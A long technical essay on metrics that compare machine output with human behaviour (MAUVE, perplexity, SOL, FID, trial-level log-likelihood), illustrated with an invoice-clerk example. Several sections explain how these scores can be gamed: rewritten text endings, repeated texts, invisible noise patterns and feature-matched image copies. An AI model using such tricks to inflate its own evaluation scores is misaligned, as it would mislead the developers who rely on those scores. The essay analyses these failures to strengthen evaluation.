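The lower temperature made the headlines much easier to tell apart from human ones, raising the classifier's accuracy from about 74% to 87%, even though the ratings alone made both models look almost indistinguishable from people. The headline model had started to write only safe, typical headlines, which looked fine to raters. But it gave its own headlines high probabilities and many of the human ones low probabilities. The invoice system that never pays would fail in the same way, because its queries all look typical but it gives zero probability to the payments that clerks sometimes make.

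HUSE is harder to use today. The models in these experiments wrote single sentences, and raters probably can't estimate how common a whole conversation is. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, and there is no simple formula for the probability of an output chosen as the best of 16. Hashimoto and colleagues also didn't train a model to score well on HUSE. If a system drops half of what people write and doubles the probability of the rest, the log-probability of each remaining text changes by only 0.69, which noise in the ratings could easily hide.

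## MAUVE and the choice of text features

A feature-space divergence measures the distance between two sets of texts on features chosen in advance, whereas a freshly trained discriminator searches for whatever separates human from machine text. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) proposed a score of this first kind that has become one of the most popular. Unlike HUSE, MAUVE needs neither human raters nor the model's own probabilities. It compares whole sets of texts, so it can detect a lack of variety. But the choice of how to turn each text into numbers can by itself move the same system's score from 1 to nearly 0.

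### How MAUVE works

Because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can each be infinite, Pillutla and colleagues compare P and Q with mixtures of the two. The calculation has six steps:

1. Run several thousand human texts and as many machine texts through a fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large, which turns each text into a vector called its embedding.
2. Pool all the vectors and sort them into k clusters of nearby vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
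3. Count the share of human texts in each cluster, p, and the share of machine texts, q.
4. Mix the two histograms: r = λp + (1 − λ)q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each λ, plot the point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(q‖r)) and exp(−c·KL(p‖r)), where c is a scaling constant.
6. Take the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if p equals q and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Suppose clerks query every invoice that lacks an order number, while a system pays them all. Half of these invoices are for travel and half for office supplies, and the clerks and the system both mention which in their notes. If the embedding mainly reflects the subject and k is 2, the travel notes form one cluster and the supplies notes the other. Then p and q are both (0.5, 0.5), so every mixture of them is too, both divergences are 0, and MAUVE is 1.

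If the embedding mainly reflects the decision, all the clerks' notes land in one cluster and all the system's in the other. Now p is (1, 0), q is (0, 1) and r is (λ, 1 − λ), so the divergences are

KL(q‖r) = −ln(1 − λ)

KL(p‖r) = −ln λ

With c = 5, the curve runs through the points ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵), and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004. Both calculations use the same notes, and in both the total variation distance between the clerks' decisions and the system's is 1.

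MAUVE scores also depend on the constant c, so two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same settings. With c = 1, the completely separated notes would score 0.5. With c = 5, the score drops only slightly when a system omits rare behavior. If clerks query 90% of some kind of invoice and pay the rest, while the system queries all of them, MAUVE is about 0.92 even with clusters that separate the decisions perfectly.

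Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, write out what the clustering discards:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(p‖q) + average divergence within the clusters

The last term is never negative, and MAUVE ignores it completely. Two texts in the same cluster count as the same, whatever they say.

### Chance differences between samples

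Two samples of human text don't score exactly 1. Usually there is one cluster for every ten texts in a sample, so two samples of 5,000 texts share 500 clusters, each with about ten texts from each sample. By a rough calculation, random differences in these counts alone lower the score to about 0.97. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, measured 0.970 for two sets of 5,000 real web documents.

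More texts won't necessarily help if the number of clusters grows with them. In a longer paper, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, prove a limit on the average error of a close relative of MAUVE. With n texts and k clusters, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The 1/k term represents the detail that clustering loses, and the other terms represent sampling noise. If k is always n/10, √(k/n) stays at 0.32 however large n gets. The bound is only an upper limit, so the real error may be much smaller. But Kornhardt and colleagues found that with k set to n/10, the MAUVE score of one language model was still changing at 5,000 samples. A developer could therefore improve a score without changing the system, by trying several values of n and k and reporting the best result.

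### Which features the clusters encode

Pillutla and colleagues credited MAUVE's success to its divergence curve. To test this, Pimentel and colleagues used eight text generators that Pillutla and colleagues had already collected human ratings for: four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods. They calculated five divergences both from cluster counts and from estimates of how probable each text was. All five agreed better with the human ratings when calculated from clusters, and two older divergences did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve. The 2023 paper by Pillutla and colleagues also suggests that the choice of divergence matters little, since scores built from different divergences of the same family correlated perfectly in its tests.

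The clusters also approximated the text distributions poorly, since the probabilities they implied for a model's texts correlated negatively with the model's actual probabilities. MAUVE's agreement with people must therefore come from which text features the embedding keeps and drops.

To find out which text features the clustering discards, Pimentel and colleagues took 5,000 human-written web articles, kept half as the reference and altered the other half. Each article's embedding was GPT-2 XL's vector for the article's last word. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the altered articles still scored closer to human writing than texts generated by GPT-2 XL. Cutting the articles to a third of their length had a larger effect. Removing all function words, such as "that" and "so", or shuffling the words made the articles score as completely different from the reference.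 Swapping the first halves of articles at random, which made them less coherent, also had a detectable effect.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring such surface features may be an advantage when ranking good language models, which rarely omit articles, but that it may also reveal ways to game the score. Text with all its articles missing can therefore get a high MAUVE score, even though anyone who reads English would notice the defect within a sentence or two and almost any discriminator, including a logistic regression that counts articles, would detect it.

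### Last word or average

A causal language model such as GPT-2 processes text from left to right and computes a vector at each token (a word or part of a word) from everything up to that point. MAUVE normally uses only the last vector. In practice, the final words dominate this vector, even though under certain assumptions it almost surely determines the entire text. He et al. (2023) reported that MAUVE scores barely change when there are errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text, and Kornhardt et al. reproduced this by replacing early words at random.

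The imbalance also appeared with a different distance on the same last vectors. Replacing ten tokens at the start of texts of up to 256 tokens raised the distance from 0.97 to 2.55, while replacing ten at the end raised it from 0.97 to 23.92, an increase about 14.5 times as large.

One alternative, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all the tokens. This reduces the bias toward the end of the text, but the score then quickly falls to its minimum. Kornhardt and colleagues damaged human texts by inserting a meaningless technical marker between words or by shuffling some of the words. The percentages are the number of insertions or shuffled words relative to the text's length.

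| Damage | Marker, last vector | Marker, mean | Shuffling, last vector | Shuffling, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| 5% | 0.789 | 0.471 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 0.062 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.456 | 0.018 | 0.356 | 0.121 |
| 100% | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

With mean pooling, adding a marker after every tenth word lowers the score almost to its minimum, so the score barely distinguishes these texts from ones with a marker after every word. It would give little guidance to a developer whose system starts out that far from human text. Light shuffling, by contrast, barely changes the score with either embedding.

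Some researchers take the text features from networks trained to recognize texts with similar meanings. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic versions of sensitive documents such as clinical notes. In *ACTG-ARL*, they warn that weak embeddings of this sort can inflate MAUVE and hide real differences in quality. Kornhardt and colleagues found similar evidence using their own distance rather than MAUVE. When they shuffled 1% of the words, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2–6% with three networks trained for similarity of meaning. Such networks learn to give little weight to small changes in wording, which is useful in a search engine but not for detecting departures from human writing.

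Hu and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for cutting texts to 128 or 256 tokens before computing MAUVE. Their clinical notes average around 450 tokens, so a limit of 128 would leave more than two thirds of a typical note out of the score. They say only that this fails to capture overall quality. It probably also inflates many models' scores, because Kornhardt and colleagues found that GPT-2's texts moved further from human ones as they got longer.

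With a stronger embedding and a longer limit, MAUVE detected a failure in Hu and colleagues' own work. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing scientific abstracts with requested attributes, such as a particular research field. The model learned to write one-sentence summaries that satisfied the requests, and its MAUVE score fell sharply. This supports using MAUVE as an outside check, but because MAUVE wasn't the reward, it is little evidence of whether the measure would remain valid as a target.

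### The original authors' defense

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues wrote that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of embedding, clustering and scaling. In 2023, after more tests, they called the embedding "crucial" but found that most of the usual choices work. Embeddings from most large language models gave useful scores, even when the same model had written the texts. So did GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Features based on matching strings of characters failed, as did methods without an embedding.

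A score is useful here if it agrees with human ratings and shows the expected trends, for example that larger models write more humanlike text. The success of GloVe suggests that even simple features may be enough for this. Averaging GloVe vectors over a text, as people usually do, discards word order. A score that ignores word order might therefore still rank ordinary language models sensibly, because these models differ from people in many ways and almost any feature reflects some of the difference.

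That is a good defense of MAUVE, but only for comparing models that nobody trained to score well on it.

### Which edits would move the score

Kornhardt, Pimentel and their colleagues mostly damaged human text and found that the score fell. Someone who wants to game MAUVE would start from machine text and try to raise the score, so part of the following table is inference.

| Edit | Last vector | Mean of all vectors |
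|---|---|---|
| Removing "a", "an" and "the" | Almost no effect (tested) | Unknown |
| Cutting texts to a third | Clear effect (tested) | Probably some effect (inferred) |
| Shuffling 5% of the words | Very small effect (tested) | Very small effect (tested) |
| Replacing words at the start | Almost no effect (tested) | Some effect (inferred) |
| Giving machine texts human endings | Possibly a large gain (inferred) | Small gain (inferred) |
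| Adding typos throughout | Small effect unless near the end (inferred) | Larger effect if frequent (inferred) |
| Changing "queried" to "paid" in a long note | Small effect unless near the end (inferred) | Small effect (inferred) |

Rewriting the endings looks like the easiest way to game the standard version. If ten tokens at the end can move a human text far from its usual place, ten well-chosen tokens might move a machine text into a cluster of mostly human texts, even if the developer leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

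The last row is the most troubling for the firm because one word can be the difference between paying an invoice and questioning it. The firm could avoid this by defining its own clusters, one for each combination of invoice type and decision, so that only a change in decisions could raise the score.

### Generative perplexity

Some newer language models, such as diffusion models, which refine a whole text at once, can't report the exact probability of a text. Researchers often evaluate them by generative perplexity, which is lower when a reference model R, such as GPT-2 Large, finds the generated texts more predictable. It is the exponential of the average of −ln R(x) per token, and lower counts as better. For whole texts, that average splits into two parts:

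−E[ln R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the system's texts are, so a system can lower its perplexity by making its texts less varied. The formula doesn't include the human distribution P.

Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 real web texts and gradually replaced them with copies of a single one. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Researchers often report token entropy alongside perplexity as a safeguard, but token entropy measures the variety of words within each text, so it stayed the same even when all 3,000 texts were identical. The change in perplexity depends on which text is repeated, because the final score is that text's own perplexity. Repeating an unusually unpredictable text would have made the score worse, but optimization would favor predictable texts.

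A model can beat human writing on generative perplexity with much less than total repetition. Kornhardt and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of the diffusion model Soft-Masked. At a temperature of 0.7, its generative perplexity was 3.2, compared with 14.9 for real web text. Yet by their own distance measure, its texts were three times as far from real ones as at a temperature of 1.0. A perplexity far below that of human text is a sign that a model's texts are far from P, as is a win rate far above 50%.

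The choice of reference model also biases the score. When GPT-2 Large is the reference model, its own texts score 7.5, better than the 8.5 for texts by the larger and more capable GPT-2 XL.

Pillutla and colleagues describe a more careful version, which compares the perplexity of machine texts with that of human texts. Under this version, a system gains nothing by being more predictable than people, but one that always repeated a single text of average perplexity would still match perfectly. MAUVE would give that system a low score, because all the copies would land in one cluster.

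### SOL and what it repairs

Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) to work without clusters and use every token. A fixed transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, first computes a vector for each token of a text. SOL then picks a random direction and measures how far each vector extends along it, which gives one number per token. It sorts these numbers and takes a randomly weighted sum of them, which reduces the whole text to a single number.

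After doing the same for n human and n machine texts, the program sorts the human results a₁, …, aₙ and the machine results b₁, …, bₙ from smallest to largest and compares them in order:

W² = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

It repeats this for at least 1,024 directions and as many sets of weights, averages W², multiplies by the number of vector dimensions and takes the square root. Lower values mean the two sets of texts are closer. If all the weights were equal, each text's number would depend only on its average vector, as in mean pooling. Unequal weights also capture how the vectors spread around that average.

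SOL rose sharply when copies of one text replaced a varied collection. It kept rising as Kornhardt and colleagues inserted more markers or shuffled more words, even after MAUVE with mean pooling had reached its lowest score. With world and sports news as the reference set, SOL rose both when they removed the sports articles and when they added business and science articles. It was also more stable than MAUVE as the sample size changed.

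Using SOL doesn't by itself remove the bias between early and late words. With GPT-2 Large, shuffling some tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, but the same damage in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so a change affects only the vectors from that point on, and few remain near the end. This version of SOL therefore barely detects damage at the end of a text, where MAUVE is most sensitive. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream, a model with 7 billion parameters that processes the whole text at once. With Dream, SOL rose from 2.49 to 4.50 for damage at the start and to 4.62 for damage at the end.

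Other repairs can have side effects. Kornhardt and colleagues also tried feeding each text twice to OLMo, a left-to-right model, and using only the vectors from the second copy. This evened out the positions somewhat, but it also moved the temperature at which GPT-2's texts had the lowest SOL from 0.9 to 1.3. A developer using SOL to choose a temperature would have picked a different one because the features changed.

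SOL matches human ratings only modestly better than MAUVE does. Kornhardt and colleagues reused the human ratings of the eight GPT-2 generators and calculated how well each score reproduced the generators' order, allowing for random variation in the scores. When both scores used GPT-2 Large vectors, their rank correlations with the ratings of humanlikeness were 0.857 for MAUVE and 0.881 for SOL. With only eight generators, swapping two neighbors in the ranking can produce a gap of this size. With Dream vectors, the correlations were 0.881 for MAUVE and 0.952 for SOL.

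Kornhardt and colleagues also prove that SOL is zero only if the two sets of texts are identical. The proof assumes that the transformer is injective, meaning that no two texts produce the same last vector. It applies to the exact distance, with every possible direction and weighting, and they acknowledge that the estimate people compute may not have this property. The proof also assumes that each vector depends only on the words up to that point, which isn't true of Dream, the model they recommend.

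Even where the guarantee holds, it rules out only a distance of exactly zero between different sets. Two samples of real web text are never identical, and their SOL with Dream was 2.07. The best model in the main comparison scored 18.97, so current models are still far from the scores at which this limit matters. But a system could score close to 2 and still differ from people in a way that affects few of the vectors. If the firm's system wrote long notes exactly as clerks do, except that it paid every invoice they would query, SOL would be above zero but possibly very small.

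The experiments put SOL under only light optimization pressure. Kornhardt and colleagues compared seven temperatures for three newer language models, and SOL was lowest at 1.0 for all three, with either GPT-2 Large or Dream. Choosing by generative perplexity would have led to 0.7, the lowest temperature they tried. SOL therefore held up when used to choose a temperature, but they did not train a system to lower it. Their other experiments scored existing models and altered human texts.

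## Feature-space distances as training targets

The clearest evidence on what happens when developers optimize a feature-space distance comes from image generation, where the reference is real photographs instead of human behavior. The standard score there, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares neural-network features of real and generated images, much as MAUVE does for text. Researchers now train image generators directly on FID, and they can check the results with other feature networks or by looking at the images.

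### What FID compares

The usual network is Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a large collection called ImageNet. A program takes 2,048 numbers per image from one of the network's last layers. It then calculates the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

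Very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance. Suppose clerks pay 75% of invoices two days after approval, 12.5% on the same day and 12.5% after four days. A system pays half after one day and half after three. Both distributions have a mean of two days and a standard deviation of one day, so a distance that compares only means and covariances is zero. But the system never pays on a day when a clerk would, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

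*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's training images and 50,000 other photographs from the same collection. If both sets come from the same distribution, a generator that imitated the photographs perfectly should also score about 1.68, rather than zero.

### An early warning

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that a developer could lower FID without improving any images. They first mapped which parts of generated portraits affected the score most. These were mostly outside the face, because ImageNet has categories for seat belts and bow ties but not for people.

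The researchers then selected generated images so that Inception's top categories, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", appeared as often as they did among real photographs. On five data sets, this lowered FID by 8–11%. When they measured the same selections with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, the distance fell by only 0.3–2.1%. With ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it fell by 3–11%, so a second network is a poor check if it learned the same task as the first.

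Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that affect FID but that people can't perceive. The selection did correct the number of apparent seat belts, but this is only a cosmetic similarity.

The problem also arose when nobody was trying to exploit it. One generator that had learned from a network trained on ImageNet reached about the same FID as another whose pictures people rated higher.

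### Training on the score itself

FID needs tens of thousands of images for a stable estimate, far more than fit in one training step. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on FID estimated from batches of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. They solved this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics over many batches, while adjusting the generator only through its latest images.

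With this method, several generators reached an FID of 0.72, less than half the score of real photographs. Like a win rate far above 50%, a score this low is a sign that the generator differs from its target. Human raters in the same study still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

Yang and colleagues also trained copies of one generator on different feature networks. None of the copies trained on CLIP or DINOv2, and the table's columns for those two networks give each copy's distance as a multiple of the distance for real photographs. The last column averages such multiples over six networks, including Inception.

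| Generator | FID | DINOv2 | CLIP | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Before this training | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception alone brought the images closer to real ones on every network, so some of the gain was genuine. But FID fell by 76% and the CLIP distance by only 10%. Training a copy on SigLIP, a newer network that also learned from captions, more than doubled its FID. Yet Yang and colleagues judged that copies trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure than the copy with the lowest FID. They judged this from sample pictures because their rater study covered only generators trained on the combination of three networks.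 If they are right, a developer who chose by FID would have picked a worse generator.

For another family of generators, called JiT, training on Inception alone made the six-network average worse. In the largest version, FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72 while the average rose from 7.66 to 10.18. Training on three networks instead lowered the average to 2.65. Both trained versions had to produce each image in a single pass through the generator's network, which is much harder than using up to 200 passes as the original did, so the harder task can't explain the rise.

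### Noise patterns and copied images

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *AdvFD* that FID can improve while images get visibly worse. They froze a generator and added the same noise pattern to every image it made, training the pattern only to lower FID. The score fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. The images still depicted the same things, so the entire gain came from a surface edit.

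Similarly, in an ordinary training run that optimized the Inception distance, that distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. Gao and colleagues call this Fréchet hacking.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, exploited the fact that FID uses only means and covariances. For each of the 2,048 main directions in which the real feature vectors vary, they placed one target on either side of the mean, at

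μ ± √(Tr Σ) · uᵢ

where uᵢ is the direction. Each target gets a weight of λᵢ/(2 Tr Σ), where λᵢ is the variance in that direction. These 4,096 points have exactly the mean and covariance of the real vectors, so their FID is zero. With one feature, a mean of two days and a standard deviation of one, the recipe gives one day and three days, as in the payment example.

The researchers then took 4,096 copies of a single picture and altered each one to move its features toward a different target. FID dropped to 11.2% of its starting value, though the pictures did not visibly change and still looked identical to one another. However, the starting FID was presumably very high, so the final score may still be poor.

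### When optimizing FID helped

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used FID as a reward for reinforcement learning, with much better results. They generated a pool of 5,000 images, replaced 50 of them with new ones, and recalculated the pool's FID. The new images received a higher reward when the FID was lower. They regenerated the pool every 10 training steps to keep it current with the generator.

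A reward of this kind can favor variety, which a reward for single outputs can't do. Suppose clerks pay 10% of mismatched invoices and a system pays only 1%. New batches with more payments bring the pool of the system's decisions closer to the clerks' and earn a higher reward. Once payments make up 10% of the pool, raising their share moves it away again. The system therefore does best by matching the clerks' frequency, at least on the features that the score uses.

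After 450 steps, the image generator's FID had fallen 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The distance on DINOv2 features, which was not used in the reward, fell 28%, from 230.39 to 164.88, so nearly all of the relative gain carried over to a different network. The sample pictures also had fewer distortions and less garbled text.

Li and colleagues report that all their metrics improved, but in their table recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726. Recall estimates how much of the variety in real photographs the generator covers. Coverage, another measure of variety, rose from 0.870 to 0.895, so there was no general collapse in variety.

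For comparison, they trained the same generator on ImageReward, which scores single images by predicting how much people will like them. The generator's images became much less varied and acquired strange rainbow patterns, and FID rose to 34.26. This supports rewarding whole sets, though the comparison isn't clean because ImageReward also differs in measuring appeal rather than realism.

Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, also used an FID-based reward, but left the generator frozen. Their program chose only the order in which the generator filled in the parts of a picture. FID fell from 4.09 to 2.78, while the average distance measured with five other networks fell only from 13.69 to 13.28.

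In that experiment, letting the generator erase and redo 32 randomly chosen parts of each picture, with no training on FID, lowered FID by 7% and the average on the other networks by 6%. The trained ordering lowered FID by 32% and the average on the other networks by 3%. Most of the 32% drop in FID therefore seems to be specific to Inception's features, although Erbach and colleagues are right to conclude that overoptimization doesn't fully explain their gains.

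### Why the results differ

The table compares the drop in FID with the change on features that the optimizer didn't use.

| What the optimizer could change | FID | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Which finished portraits to keep | −11% | −1% (CLIP) |
| The order in which a frozen generator works | −32% | −3% (five networks) |
| The whole generator, by reinforcement learning | −30% | −28% (DINOv2) |
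| The whole generator, trained directly on FID | −76% | −26% (DINOv2), −10% (CLIP) |
| The same method in a late stage of another run | −29% | +8.5% (CLIP) |

Restricting what the optimizer can change prevents visible damage but doesn't make the gains genuine. In the first two rows, the optimizer couldn't alter pixels directly, so no noise patterns appeared, yet hardly any of the improvement carried over. Full control over each image allows far more extreme results, as the altered copies show.

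The strength of the optimization probably matters more. Li and colleagues started with a generator that made obvious mistakes and stopped at an FID of 5.77, well above the 1.68 for real photographs. In that range, fixing real defects is still a good way to lower the score. A generator that already scores better than real photographs can't get closer to them by lowering FID further. Direct training also uses exact information about how each pixel affects the features. The reinforcement-learning reward gives only one number for 50 images, which makes a precise noise pattern harder to find.

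This explanation is incomplete, because Erbach and colleagues also stayed above 1.68 and their gains mostly failed to carry over. The check may also have been easier for Li and colleagues, because in Yang and colleagues' experiment the distance fell much more on DINOv2 than on CLIP. The studies used different generators and checks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of each factor.

### How well the remedies work

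Training on several feature networks helps considerably, but the networks need to differ in what they learned. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding SigLIP and MAE to Inception cut the final CLIP distance from 21.07 to 9.81 and barely changed FID. Some of this gain may come from SigLIP's similarity to CLIP. A distance of 9.81 is also still far from 1, and Gao and colleagues found pronounced artifacts in images from a generator trained on these same three networks.

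The average over six networks is also a flawed target because a very low ratio on one network can offset a failure on another. A generator with an Inception ratio of 0.5 gets credit for being closer to the training images than real photographs are, even though a perfect imitator would score about 1 on every network. Developers should check each ratio separately and treat values well below 1 as a warning.

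Gao and colleagues' remedy is to add a feature network that keeps learning during training. Its updates alternate with the generator's, as a retrained discriminator's do. The network is trained to make the distance as large as possible, and the generator is then trained to reduce it. The network could increase the distance trivially by multiplying all its features by a constant c, which multiplies the distance by c². The researchers prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have roughly the same spread. Without this step, FID rose to 10.69.

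They tested the method with three networks that took no part in training. Compared with training on fixed features alone, the average distance, again relative to real photographs, fell by 29–41% for the three sizes of JiT but by only 6–7% for the two larger versions of another generator. The best result was still 2.5 times the distance for real photographs. One comparison isolates the effect of updating the features. An extra copy of Inception improved every metric when it kept learning but made every metric worse when it stayed fixed.

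Using a different distance on the same features is a weaker remedy. Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, which, like SOL, compares sorted random projections of the vectors. MIND responds to more than means and covariances, and the altered copies lowered it only to 31.1% of its starting value. But they had altered the copies to lower FID. An attacker could instead alter each copy so that its feature vector matches that of a different real photograph. If that succeeded, every distance based on those features would be close to zero, even though all the copies would still show the same picture.

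### From pictures to human behavior

These results may not fully carry over to text or decisions. A developer can change every pixel of a picture by an invisible amount but can't change a word slightly, so the trick with the copies has no exact counterpart in writing. Text has its own edits that barely affect the score, such as removing every "a" and "the". The reinforcement-learning method needs only scores for sets of outputs, so a developer could use it with MAUVE or SOL. The image results suggest that the system would really improve while its output is far from human text, but that the score would become much less informative as it approached the value for a fresh sample of human writing.

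For decisions, the firm can replace the network's features with its own clusters, each combining an invoice type with a decision, but a system could still exploit differences within a cluster. Suppose half of all travel invoices are large, and clerks query every large one and pay every small one. A system that queries a random half of travel invoices matches the clerks' frequencies but makes the wrong decision on half of them, on average. Training on these frequencies wouldn't teach the system the clerks' rule, because random querying scores just as well.

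## Predicting human choices trial by trial

A system that queries a random half of travel invoices gives a large travel invoice a 50% chance of being queried, whereas a system that had learned the clerks' rule would give it nearly 100%. The firm can tell the two systems apart by checking the probability each system gave to the clerk's actual decision on each invoice in its records. Psychologists compare models of human choice in the same way.

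### Scoring one participant

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript from an experiment in which people learn to sort shapes. Each shape is big or small, black or white, and a square or a triangle. The participant presses K or E and then learns which key was right. In the first problem, the participant has to work out that K is right for big shapes and E for small ones.

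The person in the transcript was wrong 11 times in a row, from trial 6 to trial 16. Someone guessing would do this about once in 2,000 attempts, so the person probably had the rule backwards. From trial 27 the person was right 20 times in a row, then pressed the wrong key for a big white triangle.

To score a language model on this session, a program gives it the transcript up to each response and records the probability it assigns to the key the person pressed next. The score for the trial is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The table scores two invented models. One uses the rule and always assigns the right key a probability of 90%, and the other adapts to what this person has done so far.

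| Trial | Shape | Right key | Key pressed | Rule model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big black square | K | K | 90%, scores 0.105 | 50%, scores 0.693 |
| 16 | Big black triangle | K | E | 10%, scores 2.303 | 80%, scores 0.223 |
| 40 | Small black square | E | E | 90%, scores 0.105 | 95%, scores 0.051 |
| 47 | Big white triangle | K | E | 10%, scores 2.303 | 5%, scores 2.996 |

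The average over all T responses is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and lower is better:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln q(yₜ | everything before response t)

Here yₜ is the person's response and q is the probability the model assigns to it. If a response has several tokens, the program adds their log probabilities before averaging over responses.

The person pressed the wrong key on 18 of the 49 trials in the printed excerpt. The rule model identifies the right key on every trial, but NLL measures how well it predicts the keys this person pressed. Its NLL over the 49 trials is 0.91, worse than the 0.693 of a model that always gives each key a 50% probability.

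### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and nothing else about the trial helps to predict which. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average score of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats

If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a coin flip has an average log loss of 0.693. A model that gives A a 90% probability does worse, at 0.765, because its loss is 2.303 for each person who chooses B. A model that gives A 100% has an infinite loss if even one person chooses B.

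No other probabilities can beat the true ones on average. If people choose option i with probability pᵢ and the model gives it qᵢ, the average score splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second is KL(P‖Q). For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = qᵢ/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0

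so KL(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Accuracy doesn't have it. A model that gives A 51% and one that gives A 99% both predict A, and both are right 70% of the time.

A system optimized on negative log-likelihood does best by matching the probabilities of human choices, whereas a win rate or a frozen discriminator rewards it for always giving the most typical reply. A model can still score better than the human probabilities on a particular set of trials, either by luck or because it has memorized the answers, so researchers test models on people whose data they kept out of training.

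### Why surface humanization gains nothing

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability a model assigns to a response a person has already made. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a developer can't improve the score by adding slang or typos to its output. Instructing the model to write casually would help only if it made the person's actual choices more probable under the model.

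Typos count if people made them. In a memory experiment from the same collection, participants studied pairs of words and then typed the partner of each word they were shown. One participant answered "ARIGCULTURE" for "tea" and "PRINCPLE" for "design". The more probability a model gave those exact misspellings at that point, the more credit it gets. A model that gave typos more probability everywhere would have less left for the correctly spelled answers, and its score would usually get worse.

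This protection depends on what the firm chooses to score. If it included the clerks' notes, a 50-word note might contribute 100 nats or more, while the decision to query or pay would usually contribute less than one. A model could then greatly improve its total by learning how clerks write, even if it got slightly worse at predicting their decisions. The firm should therefore score the decisions separately.

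### The noise ceiling

When people's choices vary, even a perfect model can't reach an NLL of zero. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling, although for NLL it is a floor because lower is better. In the 70/30 example, it is 0.611.

Researchers estimate the ceiling from how much people disagree. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, for example, uses differences in the emotions participants saw in the same facial expressions. If seven people in ten call a face fearful and three call it surprised, a model given only the face can't correctly predict more than 70% of their answers.

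The ceiling depends on how much information the model has. Suppose half the clerks query 90% of some kind of invoice and the other half query 50%. The average across all clerks is 70%, so the ceiling appears to be 0.611. But a model given enough of a clerk's earlier decisions to infer which half she belongs to can score 0.325 for the first group and 0.693 for the second, or 0.509 on average. An NLL better than the estimated ceiling may therefore only mean that the estimate left out information the model had.

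### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a different trial-level measure, which requires only a record of who got which items right. Error consistency asks whether two systems fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

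c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the share is actually c_obs, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the two systems fail on exactly the same items. For example, suppose two observers each misclassify 20 of 100 images. Chance agreement is 0.68. If they share 12 of their errors, they agree on 84 images, and κ is 0.5. A machine that gets sums wrong at random would have a κ of about 0 with people, even if it made as many mistakes as they do.

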